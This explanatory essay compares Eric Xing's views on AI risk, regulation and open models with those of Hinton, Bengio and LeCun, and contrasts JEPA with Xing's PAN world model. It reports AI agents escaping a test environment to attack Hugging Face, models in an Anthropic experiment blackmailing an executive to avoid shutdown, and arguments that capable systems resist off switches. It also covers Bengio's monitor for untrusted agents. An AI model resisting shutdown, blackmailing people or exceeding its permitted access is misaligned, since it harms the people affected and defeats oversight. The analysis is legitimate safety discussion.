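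The largest model from Xing's university is now more than twice the size of GPT-3, which he was criticizing. Publishing its training data and code should help other researchers trace its errors, but does not provide the theory he wanted.

Xing has also criticized social media advertising for manipulating people's behavior. When he discussed deepfakes and disinformation with Krietzberg, he blamed the people who use the technology, as one would blame a shooter rather than a gun. He added that only AI can detect so many fakes. The comparison suits a forged video, which somebody chose to make, but not the power plant or the July break-in, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI asking them to.

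The runaway system that Xing described to Krietzberg also involves no malicious user. Its developer has told it to keep improving on a very difficult, measurable objective, so it goes on training itself and burning energy. Xing called this "a real risk." It resembles the paper-clip scenario that Choi mentioned at Davos, except that Xing's system never fights back. He therefore accepts that a machine without malice could do grave harm by carrying out its instructions, even though he doubts the extinction scenario partly because machines lack malicious intent.

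The off switch that Xing asks for would work if somebody noticed a problem in time and the system did nothing to prevent the switch's use. A capable system might have a reason to prevent it even without fearing death, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The switch would be even less useful if copies of the system were running on other computers. Xing's proposal is sensible for today's systems, but researchers who worry about extinction are asking whether the switch would still work on a much more capable one.

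At Davos, Xing called it bad design to train a system entirely on its own internal thought experiments and test it against the real world only at the end. Such a system would be harder to control. He said there would be too few checkpoints, and developers would spend energy and money for too long before seeing the result. He told Bengio that his criticism might be compatible with Bengio's concerns.

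Xing has been less consistent about how much people should understand before they act. In 2021 he objected that researchers were building bigger models "before we even understood the smaller ones." Two years later, in *The RenAIssance*, he praised a move away from "understanding everything prior to acting" and called for the courage and freedom to use a tool that people did not fully understand.

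The two positions are compatible up to a point. Nobody can understand everything in advance, and scientists often learn by experiment. A chemist can use AI to propose a drug without knowing how the model found it, because trials will show whether the drug works. But this method is safe only if failures are small enough to survive, and in 2021 Xing warned that an error in an opaque model could cause an industrial accident. He also wanted developers to understand their models before making bigger ones, but by the time he spoke to Krietzberg, he instead wanted lawmakers to collect evidence before writing strict rules.

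### Regulating products and keeping science open

Xing told Krietzberg that governments should treat science, technology and products differently. He said they should regulate users and distribution most heavily, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, and manage production more lightly and basic science very little. He said policy on self-driving cars, for example, is too slow, because he believes they already have fewer accidents than human drivers. He also thought an international agreement on AI was achievable.

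This approach suits harms that begin when a company sells a product or a customer misuses it. But the July break-in happened during a test, and one of the models involved had not yet been released, so rules that applied only to products would have come too late. Xing accepts strict rules for virology laboratories because a virus can escape from them, and software has now escaped from a test environment too. His own policy allows some regulation of research, since he said the off switch could count as regulation of science, though he wanted to keep that exception narrow.

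He also wants developers to keep publishing their models. He told Krietzberg that secrecy is not "a recipe for security," because secrets eventually get out and because more people can help contain a danger they understand. He said he feels safer driving a Mercedes because mechanics outside the company know how to fix it. He admitted that someone might turn an open model into a malicious tool, but thought such people would find what they needed elsewhere.

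Xing could cite the Hugging Face attack as a good example. When the company's staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the intruders' commands, safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used an open model on their own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on commercial ones.

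Openness can also help attackers. In 2025, AISI found that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months. It later found a smaller gap, though the later results do not cover the large jumps since February 2026. If dangerous abilities reach open models within months, keeping the best models closed only delays misuse, as Xing says, but defenders can use the delay to repair weaknesses. A developer also cannot recall an open model after publishing it, which is one reason Bengio would stop open release once people could use the models as weapons.

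### Whether regulation protects Big Tech

Xing claims that the regulation of 2023 was designed to protect Big Tech's profits. In one version of this claim, the rules undermine open-source developers. In the other, they make AI so expensive to develop that only a few companies benefit.

Some large companies had asked for rules that could have had this effect. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable models. Microsoft also supported licensing that month. Compliance costs are proportionally higher for small developers. A safety review that costs $1 million adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project and 10 percent to that of a $10 million one. Altman did tell the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers, but a company's assurance about a future law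 gives them little protection.

Xing therefore has a good case that badly designed rules would help large companies, but his claim about motive is much harder to defend. Many of the people asking for restrictions have no stake in those companies' profits, and some are criticizing the companies directly. Fortune's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026) reports a warning that the executives could be risking human extinction. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) on behalf of the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls and asked for practical solutions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *How China Is Preparing for the Risk of AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers, and they have little reason to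 protect American companies.

The companies have also fought safety rules. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023, five months before Xing's op-ed, that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down the models they controlled, a requirement much like the off switch Xing wanted. Many open-source developers opposed the bill because they feared liability for what others did with their models, which supports Xing's concern about the effects of regulation. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement.

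## How Xing compares with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and how he was received

SB 1047 also divided the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Yann LeCun opposed it. Xing's view of extinction risk is close to LeCun's, though they disagree about how to build machines that understand the world.

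| Question | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun | Xing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can present methods reach superintelligence? | Expects AGI in 5 to 20 years (Aug. 2025) | They might, so prepare now (Jan. 2026) | Language models cannot (Apr. 2026) | Not without new architectures (Jan. 2026) |
| Would such a system have harmful goals? | It would seek survival and control (Aug. 2025) | Tests already show unwanted goals (Jan. 2026) | Not with built-in limits (Aug. 2025) | Agency is "very far" off (Jan. 2026) |
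| Can people stop it? | Not by force (Aug. 2025) | Perhaps, with new safeguards (Jan. 2026) | Yes, with competent engineering (Oct. 2026) | Yes, at checkpoints (Jan. 2026) |
| Should powerful models be open? | No (2025) | Yes, until they can serve as weapons (Jan. 2026) | Yes (Oct. 2026) | Yes (Sept. 2026) |
| What should governments do? | Ban superintelligence until it is safe (Oct. 2025) | The same, and negotiate treaties (Oct. 2025, Jan. 2026) | Set safety standards without a slowdown (Oct. 2026) | Regulate products and leave most basic science alone (about late 2024) |

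### Hinton's argument from copying

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. His main argument starts from how brains and computers store knowledge differently. A person's knowledge is stored in the connections of one brain and dies with it. A digital model's knowledge is a list of numbers, so its owner can make a thousand copies, have each one study different material, and average the changes so that every copy has what all of them learned.

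People share knowledge mostly through language, and Hinton estimates that a typical sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Copies of a model the size of Xing's largest could share changes to 375 billion numbers at once. At Davos, Bengio repeated the point about copying and credited Hinton, according to dig.watch.

On the same panel, Xing said that today's models do not learn from their conversations with users, and that he could not see how a system of "that kind of dumbness" could become superintelligent and come after people. His description fits most chatbots after release, but Hinton's argument also applies to training, when developers already split the data among thousands of chips and pool the results.

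Xing also regards models' inability to learn from use as a defect that researchers should fix, and Yejin Choi told the panel that she was working on the problem. Bengio warned her that if a model keeps learning, the safety tests it passed before release may no longer apply. If this research succeeds, Xing will lose one of his reasons for confidence, and developers will have to repeat their tests.

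Hinton also argued, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, that capable agents would quickly acquire two subgoals, staying in operation and gaining more control, because both help with almost any task. He did not think people could dominate a system much smarter than themselves. He proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, since a baby is a rare case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to build such an instinct.

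In 2025 Hinton put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent and called the figure a gut feeling, which is the kind of estimate Xing objects to. That summer, the idea of giving AI maternal instincts made Hinton somewhat more hopeful. But in December he told CNN he was probably more worried than when he left Google, because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and at deceiving people.

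### Bengio's proposal

Bengio relies more on experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic published one in which AI models managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs.

Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested, but in a related version, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail more often when it had written that the situation was real (55 percent) than when it had written that it was a test (6.5 percent). The experiment is good evidence that models can act against their users to avoid replacement, but it doesn't show that they could do so without being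 caught or stopped.

Bengio's answer is "Scientist AI," and in 2025 he founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. Language models learn to imitate what people write, including flattery and lies. A Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people write what they do. If a brochure called a product safe, it would treat the claim as evidence of what the company wants buyers to believe, and separately estimate whether the product is safe. Bengio compares its predictions to those of physics, which do not depend on whom they help.

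Such a predictor could then screen the actions of an untrusted agent. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause a given harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit set by society. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. A billion actions, each with a risk just under one in a million, would cause about 1,000 harms. The method also requires accurate predictions in situations unlike any in the training data, where models tend to be least reliable.

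Bengio thinks he can keep today's architectures and change how developers train them, so he does not share Xing's view that safer and more capable AI both depend on a new architecture.

Bengio told the panel that today's open models do more good than harm. But he asked whether a biologist should publish the sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet, and said an AI able to design one would call for the same caution. He did not want a single company or government to control such systems either. He suggested having a few of them under shared control, with treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

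Xing repeated his general case against secrecy. He and Bengio agreed on continuous measurement and guardrails, but not on how to respond to a worrying result. Bengio would stop open release once models reached a certain level of capability, whereas Xing named no result that would lead him to stop it. The question is becoming urgent because the hacking abilities that AISI measured in late 2026 could reach open models within months.

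Hinton and Bengio have also asked governments to go further than Xing would accept. In October 2025 they and Harari signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### LeCun, the nearest ally

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now runs AMI Labs, which builds world models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three prizewinners not deeply concerned about AI's risks. He told Forlini that July's attack on Hugging Face was "totally preventable" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed."

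Better isolation would probably have stopped the attack, as LeCun says. But the agents pursued their task in ways their developers did not intend, which is what worries Bengio.

LeCun gave further reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He expects gradual progress across many fields, so no all-powerful AI will appear suddenly. With suitable safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Xing also points to the weakness of current systems, but he relies more on the people and institutions around AI, while LeCun relies more on the engineers who design it.

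LeCun said in Seoul that AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, since AI research depends on both.

LeCun's confidence in design also explains his response to Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts. In August 2025 he called it a simplified version of his own idea, which is to build systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. LeCun and Hinton therefore both want to build in something like an animal's drives, but they disagree about whether engineers can get those drives right before a system becomes too capable to correct.

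Someone can doubt language models without sharing LeCun's conclusion, because a new architecture could make AI more dangerous as well as more useful. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that both LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said such models are not a path to human-level intelligence. Yet Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

LeCun and Xing have also explained their opponents' warnings differently. In October 2023, LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open models, and Xing made much the same accusation in his op-ed two weeks later. Three years later, LeCun called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and described talk of extinction as terrible marketing. Calling Amodei deluded implies that he is sincere, which fits poorly with the claim that the warnings are a scheme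 to protect profits.

### How a world model should learn

LeCun and Xing disagree about how to check a world model's predictions during training.

In both designs, an encoder h turns an observation o, such as a few frames of video, into an internal state. A predictor f then predicts the next state from that state and an action a. The designs differ in how they use the next observation, o′.

LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes the new observation as well and compares the two internal states. Xing's generative latent prediction adds a decoder, g, which turns the predicted state back into video, and compares that with what the camera recorded. In simplified form, the errors that training tries to reduce are:

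- JEPA: ‖f(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖
- Generative latent prediction: ‖g(f(h(o), a)) − o′‖

LeCun avoids reconstruction because much of the physical world is unpredictable. No model can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a driver doesn't need to know. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said that video generators hide this unpredictability by inventing plausible details. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in the journal *Daedalus*, give the example of airflow, where an engineer may need to know only the lift and drag, not the path of every eddy. A JEPA can leave such details out of its internal state.

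Xing's first objection is that a JEPA can discard all information about what it observes. If the encoder turns every observation into the same constant c, and the predictor always outputs c, the error is ‖c − c‖ = 0, so the model scores perfectly without learning anything. This fails with a decoder, because one constant cannot reproduce two different scenes.

JEPA's developers prevent the collapse with extra training terms, for instance by requiring internal states to vary. The *PAN* paper (Liu, Gu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), on the world model whose development Xing led, objects that these terms are hard to tune. It also argues that a model which reconstructs observations well must predict internal states well, but that a model can predict internal states well without reconstructing observations well. The first part holds only if the encoder does not magnify small differences. An encoder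 that multiplied every measurement by ten would turn a small error in the video into an internal error ten times as large.

Xing and his colleagues answer LeCun's objection by making reconstruction less exact. PAN generates video in short chunks, and when it starts a new chunk it receives only a noisy version of the previous one. The noise hides incidental detail but preserves the layout of the scene and the direction of movement, so the model relies on these more lasting features.

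PAN also uses a language model as its predictor. Xing's team thinks words help a system reason over many steps and about situations that have not occurred. LeCun told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Before Xing spoke at Columbia, LeCun had used the same lecture series to reject language models as a route to understanding. Xing, who prefers to measure capabilities, called that debate "misguided," Currin reports.

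The evidence does not yet clearly favor either design. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent proposed several actions, PAN simulated each one, and the agent chose the best result. This raised the agent's success by 26.7 percent on open-ended tasks and 23.4 percent on structured ones, compared with using no world model. But members of the PAN team helped create the benchmark, and two of its three parts score generated video, which a JEPA does not produce. PAN also drifts over long simulations, and its actions are sentences, which are too coarse to control a robot's joints.

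*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that predicting internal states was more robust when observations were unpredictable and planning was difficult, as LeCun would expect. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, animajumdar expects pixel prediction to do better on short robot tasks, but considers it an open question which approach will do better in the long term.

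Xing's complaint that JEPA models are hard to inspect has some support. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) points out that each model learns its own internal scale, so nobody can compare two models' errors directly. A low error was also a poor predictor of how well a model planned. But earlier researchers had found a similar mismatch in models that do reconstruct observations, so adding a decoder does not necessarily solve it.

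At Davos, Xing complained about systems trained entirely on internal thought experiments. He declined to name an example, but the description resembles his usual criticism of JEPA. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because JEPA trains on real video and compares each prediction with an encoding of what actually happened. Xing's design generates video that lets a person see what the model predicts, but the video would not reveal the goals of an agent using the model.

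Liu and colleagues keep PAN's world model separate from the agent that chooses actions, because rewarding one system for both predicting and acting would bias its predictions toward the rewarded outcomes. Bengio wants an impartial predictor for much the same reason. He would use it to veto an agent's actions, while Xing's team uses its world model to help the agent succeed.

### How others responded to Xing

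Xing's hosts have mostly presented him as a builder of models and institutions. Before his Columbia lecture, Jeannette Wing called him "a phenomenal researcher," and the statistician Tian Zheng praised MBZUAI's rapid rise. Hosts customarily praise their speakers, and Wing had once hired Xing, so these introductions are weak evidence of how other researchers regard his views on extinction.

In the spring of 2026, at a school on AI in Benguerir, Morocco, Xing and LeCun debated their designs for how machines should learn. Xing was challenging the theory of LeCun, who is more famous. French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?* called the debate a rare exchange between two major voices in AI. The school had 337 participants on site, and more than 200 people followed the debate online.

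At Davos the moderator, Nicholas Thompson, also began by asking Xing about his newest model, and the discussion of danger came later. Bengio disputed Xing's confidence in checkpoints and his case for openness, but did not address the remark about a dumb system coming after people. Choi agreed with Xing in supporting open models for now, but thought current AI was unsafe, partly because it would learn from any data, including instructions for making weapons.

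Near the end, Harari said he was mainly concerned about "the lack of concern." He compared the discussion to one in 1835, five years after the Liverpool to Manchester railway opened, when a skeptic could have said that a few people were traveling between two cities and nothing else had changed.
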